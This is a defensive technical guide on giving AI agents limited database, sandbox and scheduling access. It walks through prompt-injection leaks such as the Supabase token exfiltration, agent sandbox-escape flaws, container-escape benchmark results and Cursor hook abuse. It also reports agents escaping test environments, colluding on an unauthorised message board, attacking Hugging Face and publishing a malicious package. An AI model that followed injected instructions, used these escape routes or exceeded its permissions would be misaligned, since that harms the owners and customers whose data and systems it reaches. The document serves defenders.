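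Table permissions don't stop a role from changing connection settings that can affect other users. PostgreSQL lets any role change many settings for its own session, and if users share a connection pool, one user's changes may still apply when another user gets the connection. Datadog demonstrated this on the unpatched server by ending the transaction and setting the query time limit to one millisecond. Later queries on that connection, including those from other users, failed if they took longer. By default, the pool discarded a connection after ten idle seconds, so a busy connection could stay in this state much longer.

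A leftover setting can also cause a privacy breach if it identifies the customer. *Row-level security* attaches a rule to a table, and the database applies that rule to every query, which is one way to restrict a support worker's agent to her 40 records out of 1,000. The rule often gets the customer's or worker's identity from a session setting that the application fills in. Vivek warns that a plain SET command can leave that value on the connection for the next person, and recommends SET LOCAL, whose value expires at the end of the transaction.

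SET LOCAL prevents accidental leaks, but an agent that can write its own SQL can still change the value during the transaction. If the rule relies on that value, an injected instruction can make the agent switch to a different customer. It is safer to give each group of customers its own database role and base the rule on that role. If there are too many customers for that, the owner can offer fixed queries instead of free SQL and have the server fill in the customer's number.

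HOL goes further and says that an agent could use AWS's set_config gap to defeat row-level security by turning off the row_security setting. This overstates the danger, because with that setting off, PostgreSQL returns an error instead of the hidden rows when a rule would filter a query. Accounts that are exempt from row-level security are a more serious problem.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases and publishes an MCP server for them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a demonstration by General Analysis in which text from a customer led an agent to expose secret tokens. It works in four steps:

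1. An attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions for a coding agent. They ask the agent to read a private table named integration_tokens and add its contents to the ticket.
2. A developer asks Cursor, the coding tool from the PocketOS case, to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the ticket and follows the instructions. Its connection uses Supabase's "service_role", which bypasses all row-level security.
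4. The agent posts the tokens as a new message in the ticket, where the attacker can read them.

Willison calls this combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. A single MCP server provided all three. He notes that Supabase's documentation recommended read-only mode, which would have blocked the fourth step because the agent sent the data out by writing to the database. But the agent would still have read the tokens and could have sent them out through another tool, such as one that sends email or opens web pages. Denying the agent access to the token table would have protected the tokens in either case.

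Supabase replied in September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). The post accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards can leak data. Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings against following embedded commands, tested those warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous text. It concedes that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

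It also disputed parts of the criticism, saying that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security policies, which "remain fully enforced". But it acknowledged that an MCP server may run with higher privileges, and that this one did. The agent's account was exempt from the policies, so the outcome was the same even though the protocol wasn't responsible for the bypass. The lack of reported leaks is weak reassurance, because a victim might see only an agent reading tables and posting a message.

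Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use development copies or anonymised data instead. That suits a developer building an application, and it would have prevented the demonstrated leak if the copy contained no real tokens. It doesn't help the owner of a support agent that answers questions about real customers. That owner needs to give the agent an account that is subject to row-level security and can't read tables of credentials.

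### One account for every analyst

A similar weakness affects *data agents*, which answer business questions by querying databases and running analyses. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that many connect through a shared service account, which leaves the agent to enforce each user's limits. In the paper's example, a user asks for a data dictionary with sample rows from every tax table, and the agent includes personal records that the user's own account could not open.

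The researchers devised 14 attack techniques, three of which exploit the shared account. For each technique they wrote 25 attacks, making 350 in total. They ran them on four open-source agents and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, and repeated them on one of the open-source agents with three other language models. That came to 3,075 tests, because BigQuery could not run every technique. These are the success rates for the three techniques, where success means any unauthorised effect:

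| Attack | Open-source agents | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the data falsely claims that the user has wider access | 24–56% | 0% | 0% |
| The attacker combines answers to permitted queries | 8–44% | 0% | 12% |
| The agent, given one broad request, combines permitted queries itself | 20–40% | 4% | 12% |

Each technique also exploits a second weakness, so none of these rates measures the effect of the shared account alone. The test databases used SQLite, which has no user accounts or grants, so the results for the open-source agents show how often an agent's own rules fail when the database enforces no permissions. The researchers tested the commercial services under their default access controls. They credit Databricks' results to policy instructions that stayed in force throughout a session, but didn't test how much of the protection came from those instructions rather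 than the access controls. A rate of 4% represents one attack out of 25.

Changing the language model helped with some attacks more than others. On DB-GPT, one of the open-source agents, false claims of wider access succeeded in 24% of tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 and in none with Sonnet 4.6. Attacks that combined permitted queries succeeded in 44% and 16% of tests, respectively. A model can learn to distrust a claim about access, but the second attack is harder to detect because each query looks legitimate by itself.

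Suppose an attacker asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North. If North has only one taxpayer, subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's tax. A rule that rejects very small groups wouldn't catch this, since both totals cover many people. The owner could offer totals only for a fixed set of regions and check in advance that no subtraction isolates one person. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking what an agent discloses over a whole session.

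An agent with only read permission can also overload a database. The researchers induced agents to write computationally heavy queries, including one that paired every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another that size. On an agent called LAMBDA, these attacks took an average of 46 times as long as an ordinary request, and eight exceeded the 30-minute limit. LAMBDA could not cancel a query once it had started. A time limit in the role's settings helps, but a session can change it, so the MCP server should also cancel slow queries.

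### What each layer stops

No single protection covers all these failures. The table shows what each one covers on its own in PostgreSQL, assuming that the parser accepts only a single SELECT, that the role has no write permissions or administrative rights, and that row-level security applies to the role. "Fixed queries" are queries that a programmer wrote in advance, for which the agent supplies only values.

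| Failure | Parser | One statement per call | Read-only transaction | Role grants | Row-level security | Fixed queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write stacked after a read | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Write disguised with comments or quotation marks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Company's own function that changes data | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
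| Built-in function that reads server files | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Command that runs a program on the host | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Setting left on a pooled connection | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Other customers' rows in a permitted table | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Query that overloads the database | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |

The parser stops dangerous functions only if it checks every function call in the query, including those in the FROM clause, against a list of approved functions. Role grants block writes by the company's own functions unless a function runs with its owner's permissions. Row-level security limits which rows a write can change but doesn't stop anyone from deleting a whole table. Allowing only one statement per call and then rolling back the transaction keeps changed settings from carrying over to later calls,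 because an attacker can't add a COMMIT to preserve them. A few effects, such as certain locks, survive a rollback, so closing the connection is safer.

Fixed queries come closest to covering everything, but they limit what users can ask. Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) argues that this tradeoff is worthwhile. The server gives the model a small set of tools with defined inputs and builds the query itself instead of accepting SQL from the model. Microsoft's reason is that models are least reliable on complex queries, where a subtle error is hardest to notice. Datadog is more sympathetic to letting agents write their own SQL, since businesses often need them to answer questions that nobody anticipated.

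It makes sense for most owners to decide on read and write access separately. A role with narrow read permissions limits the harm from a bad SELECT, so an analyst's agent can reasonably write its own SQL under such a role, provided the server also sends one statement at a time and cancels slow queries. An agent that deals with the public has less need to write its own SQL, because most of the questions it gets are repeated.

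### When the agent has to write

Some products let write access be turned on or off. The managed server from Cockroach Labs, for instance, starts in read-only mode and requires consent before it allows writes. The owner also has to decide which writes to allow. AWS recommends granting only the insert, update or delete rights the job needs, and only on the tables involved.

Suppose the support agent must restart failed exports by changing their status to "queued". The exports table has 20,000 rows and 15 columns. The customer who wrote the ticket has 30 exports, 3 of which have failed. These numbers are invented.

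| What the owner allows | Values the agent can change |
|---|---|
| Updates to the whole table | 300,000 |
| Updates to the status column | 20,000 |
| Updates to the status column, with row-level security for this customer | 30 |
| One function that restarts this customer's failed exports | 3 |

The count understates the benefit of the last option. With permission to update the status column, the agent could set any status the database accepts, including "completed" for an export that had failed. The function can set only "queued", and it should get the customer's identity from the ticket system or the login session, not from the model, for the same reason that Quarkslab's repaired medical assistant took the patient number from the session.

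Microsoft's server supports this approach by letting owners offer stored procedures (routines saved in the database) as separate tools. It can also restrict each role to certain tables, fields and operations. But its seven general tools, including one that deletes records, are all on by default. The sample configuration in the announcement also lets anonymous users perform every operation on a table of customers. An owner who starts from that sample should remove those permissions before connecting an agent.

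The agent should use an account with no write permissions for free-form reading, and a separate account that can call only the approved functions for writing. It shouldn't be able to open the file that holds either password, because it could then bypass the MCP server's checks.

A write function can also limit mistakes by counting the rows it is about to change. If it is meant to restart at most three exports and finds 300, it can cancel the transaction and return an error. For changes that are hard to reverse, it can record the old values or mark a row as deleted instead of removing it. The owner still needs backups that neither account can reach, because backups can be lost along with the data, as PocketOS's were. Before granting the right to change a table, the owner should also check whether the table has *triggers*, functions that run automatically after a change, sometimes with broader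 permissions than the agent's.

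## Containing the code an agent runs

Database grants limit what the support agent can do through its database login, but they don't limit the script it writes to inspect a broken export file. A check on the tool call that starts the script doesn't cover what the script does afterwards either. A sandbox limits the script even if nobody has read it. This matters because having a person read each script first soon becomes a formality. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts piled up.

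### Four kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the *host*, the machine and operating system they run on.

A *language-level sandbox* runs the code inside the harness's own process, in an interpreter that leaves out dangerous functions such as those that open files. It starts almost instantly and needs no special rights to install. But only the interpreter separates the agent's code from the harness, so one flaw in it can give the code access to everything the process has, including any API keys in its environment variables.

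*Operating-system rules* limit which files and network addresses the agent's code can use. The code runs in a separate process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limits. Seatbelt does this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. In Claude Code's version, commands can read files and write inside the project folder, but have no network access by default. Anthropic says this cut permission prompts by 84%. The commands still run on the user's own machine, so a gap in the rules exposes whatever their account can reach.

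A *container* gives the code its own file system, process list and network, but uses the host's kernel. Docker is the best-known tool for running containers. Containers start quickly, but someone has to configure them and keep them up to date. A kernel flaw or an overly permissive setting can expose the host and every other container on it. The program gVisor reduces this risk by handling most of the code's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. Anthropic uses it for code that runs in its chat product, with a new container for each session.

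A *virtual machine* (VM) has its own kernel, and a program called a *hypervisor* separates it from the host. Code that takes over the VM's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. A VM also uses more memory, starts more slowly and adds another component that can fail. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a VM and was unusable whenever the VM failed to start. Isolation also hid the agent from customers' security software, which could detect only a single opaque process. Administrators can fetch event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

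| Kind | What it shares with the host | Main cost | What one flaw could expose when the support agent runs a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-level | The harness's process | Limited language features | The harness's keys, files and connections |
| Operating-system rules | Kernel, user account, and any files or network the rules leave open | Careful rules for each system | The engineer's files and saved logins |
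| Container | Kernel | Configuration and patching | The host and its other containers |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, hypervisor, and any folders the owner connects | Memory, start-up time, poorer visibility | Only the VM if the flaw is in its kernel; the host if it is in the hypervisor |

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that ordinary containers are generally not a strong security boundary on their own. The centre recommends using at least a hypervisor, with containers inside it to remove further privileges.

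Some products use "sandbox" for something weaker than any of these. ByteDance's agent framework DeerFlow had a "local sandbox" that checked the text of each shell command against patterns and then ran it on the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-34430* (2026) reports that ordinary shell features, such as directory changes and relative paths, bypassed the patterns. The check failed for the same reason as the read-only database modes that examined a query's wording.

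### Host objects in a language-level sandbox

Code in a sandbox usually needs something from the host, such as a function that calls a tool. In JavaScript, passing in a host function or other object is risky because it has links to the objects it inherits from. Sandboxed code can follow those links to a built-in function that turns text into running code, and the new code then runs in the host, outside the sandbox.

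Enclave, a JavaScript sandbox for AI agents, had this flaw in its enclave-vm package. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22686 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a failed tool call gave the sandboxed code an error object that belonged to the host. The code could use that object to reach the host's environment variables, files and network. Version 2.7.0 fixed this in January 2026, but OSV's *CVE-2026-25533* (2026) recorded another escape less than four weeks later. Enclave's code scan missed property names that the code assembled while running, and Enclave did not fully protect error objects. Version 2.10.1 fixed both problems.

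Terrarium, a Python sandbox from the AI company Cohere, had a similar flaw. It runs Python inside a JavaScript process and supplies a mock version of the "document" object that web pages use. CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) traces the escape, CVE-2026-5752, to that mock object, which the developers had created as an ordinary JavaScript object with all the usual links to other objects. BeyondMachines' *Critical Unpatched Sandbox Escape in Cohere AI Terrarium Allows Root Code Execution* says that attackers could run commands as root, the administrator account, on the host system. CERT/CC says more precisely that they became root within the container that held Terrarium. The container was therefore still a barrier, although a weaker one against root than against an ordinary user.

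Nobody maintains Terrarium any longer, so no patch is coming. BeyondMachines advises owners to stop using it or, if they can't, to run it in a dedicated VM with no outbound network access.

The better repair for this kind of sandbox is to pass only plain text or numbers across the boundary. The harness can turn an error into a short message before the sandboxed code receives it. The interpreter should also run in a separate process that holds no keys, inside a container or VM, because a list of blocked routes can easily omit one, as the second Enclave flaw shows.

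### A control interface that the agent can reach

DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running coding agents, has a web page where the user changes settings and approves requests. The page communicates with the harness through an interface on the user's machine. In August 2026, the security firm OX Security found that the agent could use that interface too.

According to OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533*, the sandbox blocked file writes outside the project but allowed network connections, including those back to the same machine. The interface required no password and decided whether to trust a request by its Host header, where the sender names the address it is contacting. This check stopped malicious web pages, because browsers don't let them forge the header, but any other program can set it to any value. With the default settings, a sandboxed command could therefore give its own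 session full access and turn off approval prompts, and the harness recorded the change as the user's.

OX Security verified the escape with two sessions that started with the same settings. Both ran the same command to write a file outside the project. The session that had changed its settings succeeded, and the sandbox blocked the other.

The people who found the flaw reported it on 24 August, and version 0.1.2-alpha.1 fixed it three days later. VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness &lt; 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing* rates it 9.4 out of 10 and attributes it to the server checking the header instead of where the connection came from. Checking where the connection came from would stop an attacker elsewhere on the network, but not the agent, which connects from the same machine. To stop the agent, either the interface has to distinguish it from the user by requiring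 a secret that code in the sandbox can't read, or the sandbox has to block connections to the host.

Even without the escape, a hijacked agent on macOS could have read the developer's keys and sent them over the network, because this sandbox's rules blocked only file writes.

A similar fault affected a connector between Vercel's AI software kit and OpenCode, another coding agent. The connector let sandboxed code request tools on the host through a relay. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), the relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Untrusted code could pass this test and use the host's tools, which might look up secrets or deploy software, without the model making a tool call. Any check the owner had attached to the model's calls would not have run. Version 1.0.28 fixes the flaw.

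### A kernel flaw and a shared folder

On 23 July 2026, the security firm Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, an attack that escapes the VM Claude Cowork uses on Macs. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes the two weaknesses it combined. The VM had a writable connection to the Mac's whole file system, which only the VM's root account was supposed to use. The VM's Linux kernel also had a flaw, CVE-2026-46331, that let an ordinary user become root. Code inside the VM could therefore reach everything the logged-in Mac user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

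The researchers say they connected one folder, sent one short message and saw no permission prompt. They estimate that about 500,000 Mac users ran Cowork this way. The attack needed no flaw in the hypervisor because the shared file system provided a way past it.

In May, Anthropic had written that only the workspace folder the user selected and a settings folder were visible inside Cowork's original VM. That doesn't match what Accomplish found. Later versions may have changed this, or the description may have covered only what an ordinary user inside the VM could see.

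Linux developers fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, about five weeks before the disclosure, so updating the VM's kernel blocks the first step of the attack. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* quotes Accomplish's other recommendations. The most important is to share only the folders the user has connected, so that "even a full guest-root has nothing to land on". As a fallback, Accomplish suggests a read-only connection, which would protect the Mac's files from changes, but an attacker could still read and steal keys.

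The Next Web says Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, although the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. Neither article gives Anthropic's reasons. In Anthropic's defence, the kernel flaw was in Linux, not in its own code, and the new default moved many users off the affected setup. But the people who reported the attack have the better argument about the design, because the VM is meant to contain code that someone may have hijacked, and the attack started from such code.

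Anthropic did explain its response to an earlier report. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes an attack that the security firm Armadin tested on Windows. The attack ran commands as root inside Cowork's sandbox and removed the network restrictions. Anthropic replied that this didn't qualify as a vulnerability because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That objection is reasonable for Armadin's attack, since someone in that position can usually read the user's files anyway, but it wouldn't apply to SharedRoot.

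Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that local sessions now remain only for existing desktop installations, and on the Pro and Max plans only for tasks that began on the device before 6 October 2026. Cloud sessions run in sandboxes that Anthropic destroys afterwards. When a cloud session needs a file from the user's computer, it must request it through the desktop app, which can access only connected folders. But this sends the file's contents to Anthropic's servers.

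### Tools that run outside the sandbox

A sandbox around an agent's shell commands doesn't necessarily cover its other tools. In Google's coding tool Antigravity, for example, one built-in tool ran outside the sandbox.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code that required two components acting together. A sandboxed command could create a *symbolic link* (a file that redirects to another location) that pointed outside the project. When Claude Code's own file-writing process, which ran without a sandbox, later wrote to a path that included the link, it followed the link and wrote outside the project without asking the user.

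The fix is to follow every link to its real destination before checking whether the path is allowed. Anthropic gives the same rule for Cowork's shared folders. An owner can also run file tools inside the sandbox, under the same limits as shell commands.

That isn't always practical. In local Cowork sessions, only shell commands and the code Claude writes run in the VM. The agent loop, file tools, web fetches and local MCP servers run on the user's machine. Anthropic moved the loop out of the VM so that the agent could still respond when the VM failed, and says this had little effect on security because the VM still contains the code. It does, but the file and web tools now depend on a permission system in the application. Local MCP servers are like any other program the user installs, so the owner must judge each one separately.

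The harness itself can also act too early. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that Claude Code processed a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the project. In the simplest case, a downloaded repository's settings file contained a command, which Claude Code ran on start-up. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing such files.

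### Data that leaves by a permitted route

A sandbox can work as designed and still let data out. Cowork's network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. Outside researchers placed a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's API key in the user's workspace. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was on its list of permitted destinations.

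Anthropic concludes that an owner who allows a domain grants every function the domain offers. It added a proxy that inspects requests to the API and accepts only those carrying the session's own token. Allowing a code-hosting site or a file-sharing service creates the same problem, since anyone can open an account there.

Credentials inside the sandbox make such leaks much worse. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt asked the agent, among ordinary set-up steps, to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. When the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude complied 24 times. Because the request came from the user, a filter looking for planted text in web pages or tool results had nothing to detect. Keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them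 or blocking the outside address would have prevented the leak.

Network filters can be faulty too. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* reports that Claude Code's network sandbox had a flaw from its general release on 20 October 2025. Anthropic says it had found and fixed the problem before researchers reported it, and the fix reached users on 31 March 2026. Anthropic assigned no CVE number and left the fix out of the release notes. An owner who updates only when a new entry appears in a vulnerability database would have missed the fix.

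### How well models escape from containers

Marchand and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench to measure whether a model can escape a container on its own. In each test, the agent runs in a container inside a VM. The researchers plant a known weakness in the setup and put secret text in a file on the VM, outside the container. The agent succeeds if it submits that text. An agent that escapes the container is still inside the VM, which protects the researchers' own machines.

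The agent has a command line, a network connection and, in most tests, root access inside the container, but no search tool. The researchers tell it that it is in a container and should escape, but not how. Of the 18 weaknesses, 8 are configuration mistakes and 10 are known flaws in the Linux kernel or container software. The researchers grade each weakness by how long a specialist would need to exploit it.

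In the first round, each model made five attempts at each weakness, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best. The figure for the two easiest levels is calculated from their overall results.

| Difficulty | Planted weaknesses | Success rate, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (up to 30 minutes) | Six set-up mistakes, including a "privileged" container, a reachable Docker socket and a writable host folder | Close to 100% |
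| 3 (30 minutes to 2 hours) | Two excess kernel privileges, two flaws in the program that starts containers, three kernel flaws | 40% |
| 4 (30 minutes to 1 hour) | Two flaws in Kubernetes, which manages groups of containers | 0% |
| 5 (1 to 2 hours) | One flaw in a container engine, two kernel flaws | 0% |

Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of all attempts, compared with 49% for Opus 4.5. Success rates rose steadily with larger token limits. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly.

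GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, against 50% for the older GPT-5. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But in 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its tokens, and it often raised questions about authorisation. The score therefore reflects the model's willingness as well as its skill, so a low score doesn't prove that a model can't escape.

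The researchers then tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, appears to have solved 10 by the same measure. The newer model's token limit was 40 times as high, so the change in models doesn't account for all of the improvement.

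Many of the remaining failures happened because the agent crashed its own sandbox:

| Model | Failed attempts | Failures in which the sandbox stopped responding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

If each model made 90 attempts, as the design implies, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 84% of them. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it attracts attention and ends the agent's work. But a crash can still harm an owner, because a kernel that fails on a shared host takes down every container there.

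The researchers planted every weakness, so the results show what a model can do when a weakness exists. They don't show how often real containers have one, how well a model would do against a patched and carefully configured container, or whether it would try to escape without being told to. Nobody was monitoring the container. The tests also don't measure whether a model can discover new flaws, since all 18 weaknesses were already public and a model may have learned about them in training. But the agent was simple, and better tools might raise the scores.

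The six easiest tasks are the most useful to owners, because real systems often contain the same mistakes and owners can check for all of them. During a security test in 2024, the o1 model found such a mistake, an exposed Docker control interface on the test host, and used it to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

The benchmark had similar gaps during development. Models found four unintended ways to get the secret text, two of which used the VM software's publicly known default logins. The container could reach the VM's login service over the network, so those models could log in without breaking the container. The researchers removed the default logins before the final tests.

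### Agents that left their test environments in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when a large group of them escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the break-in, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.

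The test environment was supposed to isolate the agents from the outside world and from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

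On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had misconfigured the test environments. Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

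These agents were taking hacking tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a support agent would attack anyone. But they show that an owner can't assume a sandbox works just because its settings look right. An owner who runs several agents also needs to check whether they can reach one another, including through a shared folder or service where one can leave a message for another.

### Choosing a sandbox

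The owner should decide what access the code needs before the agent runs any of it. After that, the owner should add access only when a task fails without it.

1. **Choose the kind of sandbox.** If the code or its input may come from strangers, or the host holds anything valuable, use a VM that contains nothing else of value. A container inside the VM can remove further privileges. Operating-system rules are a reasonable choice for a developer who works on her own code and can judge what the agent is doing. A language-level sandbox should only be an inner layer.
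2. **List what runs outside it.** Find out where the harness runs its file tools, web tools and MCP servers. Move them inside where possible. Check the others separately, and make sure that any tool which writes files resolves links before it checks the path.
3. **Start with no network.** Block the host's own addresses and the company's internal network as well as the internet. On a cloud server, also block the metadata address, where programs on the server can often obtain credentials. If the task needs an outside service, send the requests through a proxy outside the sandbox that checks the account and the operation as well as the domain. Anthropic uses a proxy for Cowork's cloud sessions that the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass.
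4. **Share one task folder.** Never share the home directory or the whole disk, even if only root inside the sandbox is supposed to see it. Copy input files in, or make their folder read-only, and use a separate folder for results. Treat those results as untrusted, because a file written inside the sandbox can do damage if another program runs it later outside.
5. **Keep credentials out.** Start the sandbox with an empty set of environment variables, so that it doesn't inherit the harness's keys. If the code must call a service, have a program outside the sandbox add the credential and make the call. If a token has to go inside, it should expire within hours and work only for that session.
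6. **Remove access to local services.** The most dangerous is often the Docker socket, the channel through which programs give Docker commands. Code that can use it can start a new container with the host's disk attached, so access to the socket amounts to administrator rights on the host. An agent that needs to build containers should have its own copy of Docker inside its VM. Look also for the harness's control page, databases that trust local connections, and programs that hold unlocked SSH keys.
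7. **Reduce privileges and keep the software patched.** Run the code as an ordinary user, never in a privileged container, and turn off kernel features it doesn't need. Update the kernel inside the VM as well as the one on the host. Set limits on memory, processor time and disk space.
8. **Delete the sandbox after each task.** Otherwise, a planted file or changed setting can affect the next customer's work.

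Most of these decisions are simple for the support agent, because its script needs one export file and returns a short description of what is wrong with it. The harness can start a small VM with no network and no credentials, copy in the file, run the script as an ordinary user for at most a minute, and take back a limited amount of plain text. If a hidden instruction in the export makes the script malicious, the script can still read that customer's file and return a misleading description. The harness should therefore treat the description as untrusted text, like the customer's ticket.

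## Governing work the agent sets up to run later

Actions an agent sets up can still happen after its sandbox is deleted at the end of a task. The agent can save a file, schedule a job or store a note for its next session, and another program may act on any of them days later. In this *deferred execution*, one tool call sets up an action that happens later, often in another process with different permissions.

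### Two moments, two sets of permissions

At t₁, the agent makes a tool call, and a per-call check compares it with the agent's permissions, P₁. At t₂, some process produces the effect, e, using its own permissions, P₂. The agent has gained power through the delay if

e ∉ P₁ and e ∈ P₂

In words: the agent could not have caused the effect directly, but the process that acted later could.

Suppose the support agent may save files in a shared reports folder, and a nightly job runs every script in that folder under an administrator's account. A hidden instruction in a ticket leads the agent to save a script that deletes customer accounts. The check correctly allows the save because the agent has permission to write to that folder. That night, the job runs the script and deletes the accounts. The check doesn't run then because the agent makes no tool call. Any check that judges only the tool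 call has this limit, whether it is a fixed rule, an attribute-based policy, a reviewing model or a person.

A check could also read the script before allowing the write, but judging the script properly would require knowing that something will run the file, and under which account. Reading helps even less when the agent schedules a prompt instead of a script. A job with the prompt "deal with overdue tickets every Friday" has no fixed effect at t₁, because the model will choose its actions each Friday based on tickets that don't exist yet.

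Delay can cause trouble even if P₂ is no broader than P₁. The person who asked for the work may lose her access before it runs, or the facts that justified the work may change.

### Who carries out the work

| What the agent leaves behind | What acts on it later | Permissions it normally uses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | The operating system's scheduler, or the harness's own | Those of the account that owns the job |
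| Hook (a command attached to an event) | The editor, the harness or Git | The logged-in user's |
| Configuration or build file | Editor extensions, build tools, or the harness when it starts | The logged-in user's, or the build server's |
| Database trigger or job | The database server | Those of the user whose change fires the trigger, the function's owner or the job's owner |
| Stored memory | The agent, in a later session | Whatever the agent holds in that session |

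Restarting an agent doesn't necessarily clear its pending work. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers a platform for hosting agents. According to Cloudflare's *Long running agents*, the platform keeps scheduled tasks in a database and wakes the agent when they are due, even after a crash.

Database triggers need particular care because an agent can use them to act with someone else's permissions. In PostgreSQL, a trigger's function normally runs with the permissions of whoever changes the table. An agent allowed to create triggers could attach a function to the tickets table, and the function would run with an administrator's permissions when an administrator edited a ticket. The agent's database role should have no right to create triggers, functions or scheduled jobs.

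A stored memory influences the model in a later session, though no program executes it. In that session, the agent may hold permissions that it lacked when it wrote the memory.

### How a settings file got around Cursor's sandbox

Cursor, the coding tool from the PocketOS case, lets its agent write inside the project folder but is supposed to ask the user before running commands that affect the rest of the machine. In *The hook was already in the workspace*, a post for the security firm Pillar, Cohen (2026) describes how an agent could get around that restriction without attacking the sandbox.

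Cursor could read hook settings from `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project folder that uses the format of a different product, Claude Code. The settings can include a "Stop" hook, which runs a command whenever the agent finishes a turn. The agent could create this file, and Cursor would later run the hooks in it.

| | t₁: the agent writes the settings | t₂: Cursor runs the hook |
|---|---|---|
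| Process | A command inside the sandbox | Cursor's hook engine, outside the sandbox |
| What it can affect | The project folder | Anything the logged-in user can |
| Rule that applies | The agent may write project files | None specific to the hook; Cursor trusts the file |

Cohen showed the flaw on version 2.4.37 with a harmless command that opened the Mac's calculator. He gave the agent the instructions directly, but noted that an attacker could hide them in a README or a setup guide.

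NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) made the flaw public on 15 June, five weeks before Cohen's post of 20 July. The entry lists GitHub's severity score of 8.5 out of 10 and notes that the settings file could also arrive with a malicious project, without the agent writing anything. GCVE (2026) reproduces the full vulnerability record, which cites Cursor's advisory as confirmation. The record includes a 16 June assessment by CISA, the US cyber security agency, which lists no exploitation. Cohen's post has since made the method public, so that assessment is little reassurance to anyone still running an old version.

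Version 3.0.0 fixes the flaw, though neither the record nor Cohen describes the fix. Cohen suggests two repairs. Cursor could ask for approval before running a hook from the project folder, with a prompt that names both the command and the file it came from. Better still, it could run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands.

The sandbox is better because it doesn't depend on the user reading another prompt. However, it breaks some useful hooks, such as one that signs code with a key from the user's home directory. An owner can keep those hooks in a settings file outside the project, where the agent can't write, and let only those run with the user's permissions.

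Cohen blames the flaw partly on compatibility with other tools. When a product adds support for another tool's settings, its developers may protect their own configuration folder but treat the other tool's folder as ordinary project data, even though hooks from either folder run commands.

### Other files that become commands

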